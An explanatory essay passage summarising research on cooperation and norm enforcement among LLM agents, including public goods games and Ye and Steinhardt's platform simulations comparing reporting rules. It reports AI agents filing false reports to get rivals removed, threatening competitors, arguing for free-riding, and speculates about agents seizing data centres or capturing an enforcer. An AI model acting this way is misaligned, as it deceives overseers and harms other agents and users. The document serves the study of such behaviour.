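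These results are tentative. Teo warns that the choice of targets changed with the wording, and for the 7-billion-parameter model it reversed between the first round and the game as a whole. When the software could not read a model's answer, it recorded that the model had punished nobody. The leading models of 2026 are far more capable than any of the models tested.

### When punishment costs more than it saves

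Larger models can aim punishment at free-riders and still end up worse off for it. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had four models, including Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3, play a similar game with and without messages. When the common pool was multiplied by 1.6, messages raised contributions from 48% to 71% but lowered average payoffs from 184 to 128 tokens.

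Madmoun and Lahlou explain that agents who announced they would cooperate became targets for exploitation and punishment. Every contribution adds to the total, and exploitation only moves tokens between agents, so the average payoff must have fallen because punishment destroyed more than the agents gained from contributing. In a related game, a DeepSeek agent paid to punish a player that had contributed 10 tokens when others gave between 12 and 15. When the pool grew by a factor of 4 instead, messages brought contributions to 100% and also raised payoffs.

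Some models may leave punishment to others, for the same reason that a bystander may leave others to defend a victim. According to *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026), Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found in 2025 that traditional language models contributed 69–94% in public goods games with costly punishment, while reasoning models contributed 27–63% and argued explicitly for free-riding.

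Agents may not even propose punishing each other. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), groups of agents discussed and wrote their own rules in three simulated environments. None of the 30 groups proposed that agents should give up some of their own payoff to punish one another. All their penalties relied on an overseer or on the software that ran the simulation.

### False reports as a weapon

With a central enforcer, no agent has to give up some of its own payoff to punish others, but agents can use the enforcer against their rivals. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, simulated three such settings, in which agents marketed products on social media, competed as chatbots for users, or fished in a shared lake. The agents had to follow rules, such as a ban on deceptive claims, and could report each other for breaking them. An agent removed by the enforcer earned nothing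 from then on, which left more for its competitors.

Half the agents in each run were good and half were bad. Ye and Steinhardt made some of the bad agents by training a model on harmful advice and insecure code, neither of which was related to the simulations. They made others with prompts that ranged from telling the agent to win at all costs to explicitly telling it to use reports as a weapon.

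Under the simplest rule, the platform removed every agent that anyone reported. A false report was therefore an attack that always succeeded (p = 1) and cost the attacker nothing (c_A = 0). The specially trained bad agents discovered this by themselves. In the social media and chatbot settings, they filed so many false reports that the platform removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. A few also tried to threaten competitors or organise other agents to report them.

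In the fishing setting, the same agents mostly told the truth. A rival that took too many fish harmed them, so they gained most by reporting the agents that had overfished. But when prompts told agents to win no matter what, false reports got most of the agents removed within three rounds.

Ye and Steinhardt compared five rules. In their scores, 1 means that a rule did no better than removing agents at random, and higher numbers mean that it separated bad agents from good ones more accurately. The middle columns are for the specially trained bad agents:

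| Rule | What the platform does after a report | Social media | Chatbots | Fishing | Worst of 12 settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Naive** | Removes the accused | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 |
| **Checked** | Removes the accused if a small model confirms the report | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 |
| **Backfire** | Also removes the reporter if the model rejects the report | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 |
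| **RepVote** | Gives more weight to reporters with good records before checking | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 |
| **EscRepVote** | Does the same, but penalises each further false report more heavily | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 |

Backfire penalizes false reports, as deterrence theory recommends. It worked very well against agents instructed to abuse reports, but it also removed honest agents that had made a mistake. Among the chatbots, it did worse than chance. This is the danger of harsh retaliation on uncertain evidence, except that here the error harms the agent that made the report.

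The last two rules rely on reputation. Under RepVote, an agent with v confirmed and f rejected reports has a reputation of

(2 + v)/(3 + v + f).

A new agent therefore starts at 2/3. After three true reports and three false ones, its reputation is still 5/9, or about 0.56, so it can keep its influence by mixing lies with accurate reports. EscRepVote makes this harder by penalizing each false report more than the last. With a penalty factor of 3, the first false report counts as 3, the second as 6 and the third as 9, and the same agent's reputation falls to 5/24, or about 0.21. The platform checks an accusation only when the accusers' reputations add up to at least 2/3. A new agent can trigger a check alone, but if every accuser had a reputation of 0.21, it would take four of them.

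EscRepVote was the best or second-best rule in 11 of the 12 settings. It gradually takes away a lying agent's power to do harm, but never removes the agent for lying. Unlike a threat, this works even if the agent does not care about the consequences or fails to foresee them. However, Ye and Steinhardt did not test agents that tried to fool the model that checked the reports.

### Where there is no platform

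These studies are better evidence about agents that share a platform than about rivals that could go to war. An agent that gives too little to a common pool leaves the others slightly poorer but still able to respond in the next round. The results on repetition therefore apply most directly to harms that a victim survives, such as the theft of some computing time, and hardly at all to a first strike that destroys the victim.

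Contracts and mediation also worked in CoopEval because the software running the game enforced them. A contract that makes a raider pay its victim is useless if the raider can seize the victim's data centre and then refuse to pay. A mediator can't prevent an attack if an agent can take back its decision at the last moment. Agents on separate hardware would need some other way to bind themselves, such as the programs described earlier that read each other's code.

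A platform operator can remove an agent because it controls access to the platform. A cloud company could cut off an agent that attacked another customer's agent, even if the attacker was much stronger than its victim. If the attacker runs on its own machines, removing it means fighting it, and the other agents must again decide who will bear the losses. An enforcer is also worth capturing, because an agent that controlled it could remove all its rivals.

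Gossip requires the least central power, since agents only need to be able to talk to each other and be free to refuse to deal with an aggressor. But the aggressor then loses only future trade, so refusal would not deter a system that could take or make everything it needed.
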